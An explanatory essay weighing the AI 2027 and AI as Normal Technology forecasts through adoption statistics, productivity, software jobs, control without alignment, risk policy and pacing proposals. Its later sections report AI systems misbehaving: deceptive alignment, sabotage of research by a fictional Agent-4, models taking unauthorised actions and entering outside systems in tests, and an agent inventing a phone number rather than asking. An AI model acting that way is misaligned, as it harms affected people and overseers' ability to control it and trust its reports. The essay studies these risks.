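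The two sides are describing much the same behaviour. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan, as Alexander does, is getting a second opinion. The survey figures of 76 percent and 12 percent come from about the same time, so they must reflect different questions or different groups of doctors. Alexander is right that this kind of adoption can bypass institutions, so the sepsis tool is a poor guide to how fast it will spread. But a hospital where every doctor consults a chatbot still has the same beds, staff and waiting lists. Faster work may not help clients much in law either. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that lawyers compete with one another, so both sides may simply use AI to write more.

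Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* cites ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in two months as an example of fast adoption, and notes that Instagram and Netflix took years longer. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to a popular chart showing the same figure, arguing that a social network is of little use until other people join, and that Netflix began with few films and required a subscription. Two months is also too short for anyone to change how they work. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users.

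Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that AI adoption feels different, and that they had been wrong to dismiss the feeling as a bias. In the 1990s, people heard about the internet years before they could afford a computer, so they had time to get used to the idea. Now everyone gets each new AI capability at once and has to decide immediately whether to use it, even if they usually decide not to.

### The fastest adopters

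Alexander's more important objection was that the most aggressive adopters, not the most cautious, would set the pace. The AI 2027 scenario depends on only three groups adopting AI quickly: AI companies, governments (especially politicians and their staff) and armed forces. The companies use AI to speed up their own research. Alexander expects that once they have superintelligence, they will use it to remove other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

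Alexander's evidence about governments was partly circumstantial. On the day AI 2027 came out, several news outlets reported that AI might have determined President Trump's tariffs on different countries. The tariff formula made little economic sense, but four popular chatbots suggested it when people asked how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI and would not say who had done the calculation. In a survey, 51 percent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. By July 2025, the US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, well over a year before the equivalent event in AI 2027. Alexander admitted that he did not know what the military was using AI for, and the contracts do not show that anyone lets AI make important decisions.

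The story that an official used AI to work out tariffs would, if true, be a good counterexample to "AI as Normal Technology". Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that safety already severely limits how fast AI spreads into highly consequential tasks, but no regulator has to approve an official's tariff formula the way one approves a medical device. Hours of use wouldn't measure the effect either, since the official could have got the formula in a few minutes. Alexander compares this to Amazon, which changed shopping although the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it.

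In this story, though, people still decided whether to adopt the formula and could drop it later. For governments to lose control as they do in AI 2027, officials would have to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer overrule it. Surveys of how often officials use AI don't show whether this is happening. The argument is much better supported for AI companies, which already use their own models throughout their research.

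### Businesses and workers in 2026

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent did from December 2025 to early May 2026. The share had passed 21 percent by the second quarter, according to TechInformed's report on a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Six months earlier, just over 20 percent of businesses had expected to be using AI by then. In 2023, businesses expected the number of users to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent.

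Older figures from this survey are much lower, partly because the question changed. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that the Census Bureau used to ask whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, but since November 2025 has asked whether it uses AI in any business function. A graph that joins the two series therefore shows a false jump in AI use when the question changed.

Most businesses are small, so counting each one equally understates the share of people who work where AI is in use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when firms were weighted by number of employees. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), about 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work in November 2025. The surveys cover somewhat different populations, but if they are roughly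 comparable, many people were using AI at firms that said they did not use it. This supports Alexander's claim that workers don't wait for their employers to adopt AI.

He also wrote that his adoption figures were "the lowest they will ever be". Surveys of AI use at work give conflicting results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists two that show continued growth towards 50 percent of workers and one that shows a decline. Executives in seven countries, surveyed between May and July 2026, expected little growth in the number of firms using AI. On balance, only 4 percent of firms expected to start using it within three years.

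The most detailed evidence comes from a survey about tasks. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers up to ten important tasks from their occupation and asked which they did and which they used AI for. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used AI, but no task was done with AI by more than 70 percent of the people who did it. In most occupations and for most tasks, only a minority of workers used AI.

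AI's capabilities do not easily explain differences in its use, because people doing the same task can generally get the same models. Clerical workers used AI less than researchers had predicted from their tasks, possibly because of privacy rules or weaker technical skills. People with more freedom in their jobs tended to use it more than predicted. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) also found in *Mind the Gap*, a comparison of the United States with Europe, that adoption was closely linked to how firms manage staff and whether they encourage AI use. These findings favour Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect habits and organisations to limit adoption even where the technology works.

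The obstacle may be temporary, however. Bick and colleagues found that people who had used AI for longer used it for more tasks. Someone who has learned to use it for writing reports may soon try it on a budget, so use within each occupation could deepen even if the models don't change. This wouldn't take decades, though a firm full of experienced users might still not have reorganised its work.

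### Revenue, output and productivity

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd also found that people were using AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4 percent.

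Of the economic figures, revenue best supports AI 2027. People and firms do not spend this much on something they hardly use, and the money pays for more of the computers that AI companies need for research. But even if every customer were American, $100 billion would be only about 0.3 percent of US GDP. The benefits may also come long after the sales, since factory owners bought electric motors long before they rearranged their factories.

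So far, building AI has affected the American economy more visibly than using it has. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, extra spending on data centres and their equipment had reached 1.3 percent of GDP. About 1 percentage point of this went on imports, which do not count towards GDP, and higher interest rates held back other spending. The boom therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the accompanying rise in share prices. The boom and the rise in share prices together lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

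These numbers don't measure AI's usefulness. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it productively. Furman left out any gains from using AI, which he thought were beginning to appear but were "debatable and not large". According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), he had guessed in July that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. If workers turned all the time they say AI saves them into equally useful work, output per hour would have risen by roughly 2 percent. The difference suggests that workers overestimate the time saved, or that much of it does not become extra output.

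Economists disagree about whether larger gains have begun. In February, Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported one expert's view that American productivity growth had doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investments in AI. This is the rising part of a "J-curve", in which measured productivity first stagnates or falls while firms learn to use a technology. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the recent improvement mostly has older causes and date its start to before generative AI spread. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that productivity growth had slowed again in 2026.

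Furman thinks perhaps 10 percent of firms have learned to use AI and are getting much more done. He says most haven't started using it on a large scale, and some have become less productive because they are paying people to experiment with it. He expects annual productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 percent to 2.5 percent. Economists would consider that a large increase, but it would disappoint people in Silicon Valley who expect 10 percent.

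Most of these figures fit both forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect output to respond slowly, and AI 2027 does not forecast a superhuman coder until 2027. The effects on jobs are also small so far. Carollo and colleagues describe them as mixed, with some evidence that AI has affected young workers and a few narrow occupations. Software engineering is a better test of the two forecasts because AI is unusually good at it, software engineers adopted AI early, and few laws restrict its use there.

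### What happened to software engineers

In February 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, predicted that by the end of the year everyone would write code and the job title "software engineer" would start to disappear (Fortune (2026)). He was right about the code, since many companies and teams now have AI write nearly all of it. Narayanan acknowledged this in the autumn, but noted that these companies and teams still need engineers and release software only moderately faster, and that it is unclear whether their users are better off.

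In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that AI speeds up only the coding, not deciding what to build or taking responsibility for the result. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in which AI agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases.

If writing code became eight times faster and nothing else changed, an overall gain of 30 percent would mean that coding had been about a quarter of the work. That is within the range of 9 to 61 percent that earlier studies found. Counts of code and releases are both imperfect measures, since AI may write longer code than necessary and each release may contain more than before. Even so, the gap between them is large enough to show that the percentage of code written by AI is a poor guide to how many engineers a company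 needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor also examined well-known layoffs that companies or the press had blamed on AI. Block, a financial technology company, announced 4,000 job cuts in February and attributed them to AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. When the software company Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, its chief executive said none of the cuts had to do with AI. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21 percent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 percent had made them because of AI they were already using.

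New York asks companies to tick a box on their official layoff notices if AI was a cause. By late May only Nespresso had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. The notices may understate AI's role, because a company that mentions AI to investors may prefer not to mention it to the government. Layoffs are also a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say. Companies can cut staff more cheaply by hiring fewer people and waiting for others to leave.

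Hiring seems to have slowed. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that the number of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reassuring, partly because the estimate misses people who become self-employed. But after three years, an effect of that size would leave the profession about 9 percent smaller than it would have been without AI. The estimate rules out sudden mass replacement at the abilities AI had by mid-2026, but it doesn't rule out a substantial effect on people trying to enter the profession. AI 2027 did not predict mass replacement by then. Its chapter on late 2026 describes turmoil among junior software engineers, while people who can manage teams of AIs do very well.

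In the longer run, cheaper code may be good for engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for software to grow as its price falls. Demand for food, by contrast, is limited by how much people can eat, so machines put most farm workers out of work, while the number of American programmers grew from almost none in 1950 to millions. The argument is reasonable as long as each new piece of software needs an engineer. If AI could also decide what to build and check the result, demand for software could keep growing without creating jobs for people.

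Narayanan and Kapoor say that better models will not remove the need for human oversight, but some of their evidence depends on how good the models are. They cite a study of volunteers' coding sessions in which only 44 percent of the code that agents produced survived into the finished work. Code that people accepted with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the human rate. More reliable agents would make fewer mistakes and so reduce the work of checking. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even then, societies can choose to keep people accountable through laws and professional norms. The jobs would then depend on what the law requires and customers demand, but Narayanan and Kapoor chose software engineering as their test partly because it has so few regulations.

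## Can people stay in control without solving alignment, and what should governments do?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep supervising AI at work because badly supervised AI makes expensive mistakes. Supervision has to do much more for their safety argument to hold, because it must prevent a catastrophe even if nobody knows how to give an AI system the right aims. In their September 2025 guide, published in AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that control without alignment is possible, needs no scientific breakthrough and "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

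### Ordinary precautions

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give a very limited role both to trusting an AI system to behave and to having a person approve everything it does. If someone has to approve every action, the AI saves little time, so the person either starts approving without looking or loses business to a less careful competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that engineers already use on other complicated systems, such as regular audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, and access only to what a task requires. For example, automated trading probably contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, whatever the trading programs are trying to do.

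Narayanan and Kapoor also want the main defences to be outside the AI model, where an attack would do its damage. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so training it to refuse harmful requests will either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters and browser warnings can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. Companies that sell the materials for a biological weapon can check their customers, wherever those customers got their instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same defences to help against a misaligned AI system, even when no criminal is using it.

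Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an obviously misaligned system would ever get much power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. A cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine the inside of a model, and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

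Alexander, in his reply for the AI Futures Project, doubted that companies test their systems this carefully. In July 2025, after what he described as an untested update, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it offline, then restored it. The incident is a good example of a company skipping the tests that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, but not of a failure that nobody could correct, because Grok had little power to misuse and xAI did intervene.

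### A much stronger adversary

Alexander mainly objects that ordinary precautions are designed for ordinary opponents. He borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password is enough against everyone except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, which nothing can stop. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security, but they still need to know whether their own employees are spying for the enemy. For the same reason, Alexander would rather build a superintelligence that doesn't want to harm people than try to contain one that does.

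Alexander still thinks control is useful while AI is close to human ability. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, a mediocre control system helps people survive long enough to find something better. He also accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable or independent. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on people with AI tools keeping up with the most capable systems, while Alexander's depends on some system pulling far ahead of those people and having harmful aims of its own. Their disagreement about control is therefore mostly about how capable AI will become.

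But people who rely on AI to help them keep up also need to trust that AI. Alexander points out that there may be no defence if the defender's AI is also misaligned, as when the American and Chinese AIs make their own deal in AI 2027's race ending. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people could use simpler, more reliable AI for help. That works only if the simpler AI can recognise what the more capable one is doing, so "control without alignment" still needs some AI that people can rely on.

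Defences outside the model also protect some places better than others. An email filter can protect a bank from AI-written fraud, but it can't stop a model from sabotaging research inside the company that made it, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027. Preventing that sabotage depends on the company's own monitoring.

### What the evidence from 2026 shows about control

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about, or that appears only in particular situations. It considers them only "somewhat likely" to succeed against hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. It therefore does not rely on safeguards alone, but also on evidence that severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely. It acknowledges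 that models might recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. Anthropic also disclosed a gap in one of its safeguards against misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

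In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

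The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much more access for its November review of the risks from automated research. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. METR (2026) had made a similar criticism in May, when it found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that automated research posed a very low risk.

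If today's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, their record is weak evidence about whether people could control stronger ones. A leading company had strong reasons to demonstrate control but had not convinced its reviewers. That makes it harder to believe that control is easy, though it doesn't show that control will fail.

Models had also done real harm in tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The tests ran without the security safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so this rate does not apply to ordinary use. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, Piper (2026) cites a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing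 AI models.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which the company's models got into outside systems without permission. Anthropic found three in its first search. It discovered the fourth, from January, only in August, and then searched about 481 million records without finding another as serious.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that none of this was a catastrophe and that the UK institute has since changed how it runs such tests. They expect people to learn from small failures. But Anthropic took about seven months to discover the January case, and the takeoff in AI 2027 lasts nine months. Discovering failures this slowly may be safe if AI improves over decades, but not in a takeoff that fast.

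### Acting on risks that nobody can measure

Governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster that may be impossible. One common method is to multiply the cost of the disaster by its probability. By this method, a $100 billion policy that would certainly prevent a $10 trillion disaster is worth the money if the disaster has more than a 1 percent chance of happening.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this method fails for AI because nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of similar drivers, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. AI catastrophe has no comparable past events and no precise model, so forecasters give personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. If their estimates run from 0.1 to 10 percent, the $100 billion policy is worth between $10 billion and $1 trillion,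 and the calculation is no help in deciding whether to adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative because research might show that the risk is zero. They don't expect research to show that for nuclear war. Alexander answered that someone with perfect knowledge of the future would give either event a probability of 0 or 100 percent. He added that unknown facts could settle whether each will happen, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon and whether future AI will act on goals of its own.

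He also doubted that history provides a usable probability of nuclear war. One nuclear conflict in 80 years suggests about a 12 percent chance per decade, but no sensible forecaster would keep that figure if a president announced a nuclear attack on live television. Two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed by a factor of ten about a person's yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Alexander conceded that AI is even harder to forecast, but considered this a difference of degree.

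He also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standard unevenly. They want governments to worry about AI eroding social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that risk either. They can cite the upheavals of the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, but those don't provide a probability. If policymakers can act on a plausible argument in one case, they need some other reason for not acting on one in the other case.

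To show the danger of waiting for certainty, Alexander quoted a column by the economist Tyler Cowen from 3 March 2020. Cowen described "growthers", who extended the rising curve of COVID cases, and "base-raters", who thought very bad outcomes were unlikely because most of the world does not change quickly most of the time. Base-raters are often right, and Cowen was unsure which side to believe, though he leaned towards worrying. Alexander acknowledged that critics could accuse him of picking a scare that came true over one that didn't, such as the 1910 panic about Halley's Comet. He replied that he was asking only for ordinary judgement under uncertainty, and he objected to treating a risk as zero just because nobody can measure it.

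This is a strong argument against doing nothing, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose. They want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the pair's own assumptions turn out to be wrong. They also think the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On either view, then, uncertainty about AI supports preparations that burden people little, but it leaves open whether governments should impose heavier restrictions, such as stopping a company from training its next model.

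### Resilience and its costs

Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would be useful whichever forecast is right. These include protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents, hiring technical experts in government and helping defenders use AI to find weaknesses in their own software. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty directly. For example, very little is known about how criminals use AI, because public databases of incidents rely on what journalists report.

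AI as Normal Technology also recommends that governments encourage competition, spread authority among several regulators and allow companies to release open models, which anyone can download and run. It warns that if everyone depends on a few models, a single flaw will expose everyone, as happened with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The paper admits a trade-off, since open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. For now, it recommends pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

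*AI as Normal Technology* rejects nonproliferation, its term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls and licences. It argues that knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread, that enforcement will get harder as training gets cheaper, and that relying on these limits distracts people from preparing for their failure.

Alexander doubts that spreading AI widely would help a government respond to a shock. He argues that after a terrorist attack, officials could cut off the terrorists' money more easily in a world with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. He also says his group does not want to ban open models without restricting the big companies, because it expects the companies to reach dangerous abilities first.

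The two comparisons are useful for different kinds of failure. When people use a variety of products, a flaw in one affects fewer of them. Having a few central suppliers makes it easier to withdraw something dangerous. Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, so the case for openness is weakest for the most capable models. Concentrated power is also less of a worry with a slowdown that holds back the leading companies than with a licence that protects them from competitors.

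### Proposals to slow the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Pacing AI means influencing when systems of a given capability arrive.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most ambitious plan for slowing the development of superintelligence. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios reported that the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready. Even with the delay, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70 percent a year.

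During a long delay, computers that nobody may use to advance AI would pile up, and they could power an extremely fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. The scenario therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent modelled on the nuclear one. A reader commenting on the announcement thought the politics were the weakest part, arguing that leaders who took superintelligence seriously enough to sign such a deal would probably just take over the AI companies.

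The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week after the employees' letter, describes what the US government could do alone:

| Proposal | What companies would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving their best models, for example by using all their computing power to serve customers | They could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | Use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish | Most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak |
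| Older models only | Do AI research only with AI that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below a set level | Assessors' judgements are subjective, and companies will try to influence them |

The group would start with the simplest measures and work towards the limit on risk, which it considers the best option if governments can carry it out well. Publishing safety research is meant to discourage companies from secretly using their safety allocation to improve their models, since a company that did so would pay for the work and share the results with every competitor.

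The limit on risk depends on the kind of probability that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. The group's example is a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent, which for three companies means roughly 1 percent per company per month. Over 18 months, that monthly limit gives a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent, which is close to the target. But the policy is meant to lengthen the takeoff. Over 30 months, the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60 percent, so regulators would have to tighten it as the slowdown continued. Even 1 percent per month is far more risk than American aviation rules allow, which is a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

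An American slowdown could let China take the lead, but the AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up even if American companies stopped. It estimates that China is only four to eight months behind, but expects catching up to take longer because much of China's progress comes from copying American companies' models and methods. The United States could therefore gain about a year by acting alone, and years or even decades through an international agreement. A slower pace would also give American companies time to improve their security before they build AI that would be more dangerous if stolen.

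Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for countries to race. They compare AI to nuclear power, where accidents mostly hurt the careless country, so each government has its own reason to be careful. But they leave out military AI. Alexander considers the military central to any arms race, since armed forces now depend on the same companies as everyone else.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend measures they think would be worthwhile even if the fears behind the letter proved exaggerated. One is for the United States to use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying an agreement, without committing to a slowdown yet. This is the most practical form of Alexander's argument for preparing early, because governments can't quickly improvise trusted auditors or inspection equipment in a crisis.

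In the summer, the AI 2027 authors and their colleagues agreed that aggressive pacing should begin by the time the automated coder arrived, but disagreed about whether to start immediately. By November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues were saying it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow development. They wanted an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards.

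On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. Smaller-scale research continued, and the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A company can evidently delay a large training run without slowing AI much, which is a reason to restrict automated research as well.

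### Keeping people in the loop of AI research

Narayanan, on the other side of the debate, argued in his September 2026 note that AI research would still depend on people even if AI did every task they gave it. He considers this human bottleneck good for safety because it gives people many chances to notice a problem and intervene. Full self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, could remove those chances.

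He therefore suggested that this closed loop is a more important and practical target for regulation than superintelligence, levels of harm or compute thresholds. A compute threshold applies to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whether or not people understand and direct the work. A rule about closed loops would cover the process that worries both sides and leave hospitals and accounting firms free to adopt AI.

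The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would also slow that loop. Under it, OpenBrain could not have used its superhuman coder for research until December 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the story. The group thinks people who doubt that self-improvement will be fast might accept the rule. If they are right, new models won't speed up research much, so researchers would lose little by using old ones.

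Regulators would find it harder to tell when a loop has closed. A company could have one person approve each new model, even if that person didn't understand how the AI had made it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that people who must approve everything end up as rubber stamps. Narayanan welcomed OpenAI's statement that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. But Piper reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both intend AI to do most of their research soon, with people eventually only reading results and reviewing reports. A company that works this way might comply with a ban on fully closed loops and still have very little human oversight.

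## What have the two sides agreed on, and has the agreement held?

On 12 November 2025, seven months after their rival forecasts came out, members of the two teams published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They listed eleven points of agreement about the next few years and about policy, but still disagreed "wildly" about the long-term future.

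### How the statement came about

The two sides had already been talking. Kapoor had debated the AI 2027 side in public in May 2025, and he and Narayanan wrote in AI as Normal Technology that they had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations over about a year.

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. Over two days they looked for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. This makes sense in hindsight, because AI 2027 predicts that progress will speed up dramatically only around the time AI automates AI research. Until then, both sides expect AI to improve steadily and spread gradually.

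The longer-term argument went less smoothly. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop's report, wrote that participants easily talked past each other because they had different pictures of what happens as AI takes over more of the research:

- **Explosion:** AI makes research 10 times faster, then 100 times, then 1,000 times, and overcomes each obstacle along the way.
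- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the work, but the results are too small to keep the process going, and abilities level off early.
- **Bottleneck:** Some tasks, such as devising whole research programmes, resist automation and hold everything else to a manageable pace.
- **Expanding pie:** Whenever AI takes over a task, further progress turns out to need some new kind of work that only people can do. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it.

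Toner and her co-authors adapted their diagrams of the last two from a post by Kapoor.

Carlini then brought the group together and wrote a first draft of the joint statement, based on conversations at CSET, at a conference called The Curve and elsewhere. The others rewrote it until it matched their views. It represents Kapoor and Narayanan on one side and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen on the other, but not Scott Alexander or Romeo Dean, who also wrote AI 2027.

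### AI before and after strong AGI

The AI 2027 team agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all.

Much of this follows from the definition of strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. Suppose AI takes over a firm's bookkeeping. The bookkeeper can move to advising clients, as long as AI can't do that too. Strong AGI could by definition, so the bookkeeper would have no other work to move to. Someone can accept this whether they expect strong AGI in three years or never.

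But the AI 2027 side also accepted a real prediction, that before strong AGI, automating part of AI research would speed up overall progress, "but not dramatically so", because something else would become the bottleneck. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by autumn 2026 casts doubt on this. AI still could not do the most important research without people, yet Anthropic's own safety policy treats a doubling as a sign of dramatic acceleration. A doubling is still small beside the 25-fold speed-up that AI 2027 expects from a superhuman AI researcher, so the prediction has not clearly failed. The AI 2027 side had also qualified its agreement in a footnote, which says that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

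Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. This is the clearest test they have offered of a view that critics find hard to refute, but it has a loophole. They think strong AGI depends on a system's environment as well as the system itself, and that building it will require a feedback loop with the real world, so passing every laboratory test would not be enough. They have also argued that people might not know whether someone had built AGI even after the fact. In practice, the test will be conclusive only if AI is visibly doing most people's jobs by the mid-2030s.

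### Benchmarks and everyday tasks

The signatories thought that AI might match or beat human experts by 2027 or 2028 on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. On many benchmarks, AI reached that level early. By spring 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had reported in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that models had saturated many prominent benchmarks in two years and were close to saturating some of the replacements. Anthropic said that its Mythos Preview model had saturated many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored tests.

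ARC-AGI-3, one of the benchmarks the signatories named, stayed difficult for longer. It is a set of simple games that come without instructions, rules or goals. When it launched in March 2026, leading models scored about half a percent, according to the research digest MINT. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, against an estimated 48 percent for the average human tester. The same model had scored 13.3 percent under the official set-up, which discarded its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI nearly tripled the score by changing two settings, so a low score does not always mean the model lacks the ability.

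Both sides predicted this, but they disagree about what the scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. AI 2027 sees a smaller gap between scores and useful work, and treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

Neither side would be very surprised, either, if AI still could not reliably do ordinary chores at the end of 2029, such as booking a flight to Paris on a normal website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not book the wrong city, whereas an AI agent might get lost in the website, fail to book anything and then lie about it. AI 2027 expected such faults to disappear within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected them to last much longer.

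CRUX, a project that Kapoor and Narayanan started in 2026, ran a close test. In its first experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. In 45 minutes, and for about $25, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. While it waited, the agent checked for news every five minutes, which brought the total cost to about $1,000. The team told Apple about the experiment four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon use agents to submit thousands of apps.

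The agent's mistakes were very basic compared with what it achieved. It could not find login details the team had already given it, so a person had to step in. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one, and the team noticed only later. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing.

Kapoor and his co-authors also describe a small shop that Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run. The first version lost nearly all its revenue. A later one reported a profit every week, but Wall Street Journal journalists still talked it into giving everything away. This fits the signatories' expectation that AI would do well on average but occasionally fail worse than any person would. Each example is a single case with models that companies have since replaced, so neither shows how reliable the best agents were in December 2026. The prediction was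 also so cautious that even an AI agent that booked travel perfectly in 2029 would hardly refute it.

### New science and the date of strong AGI

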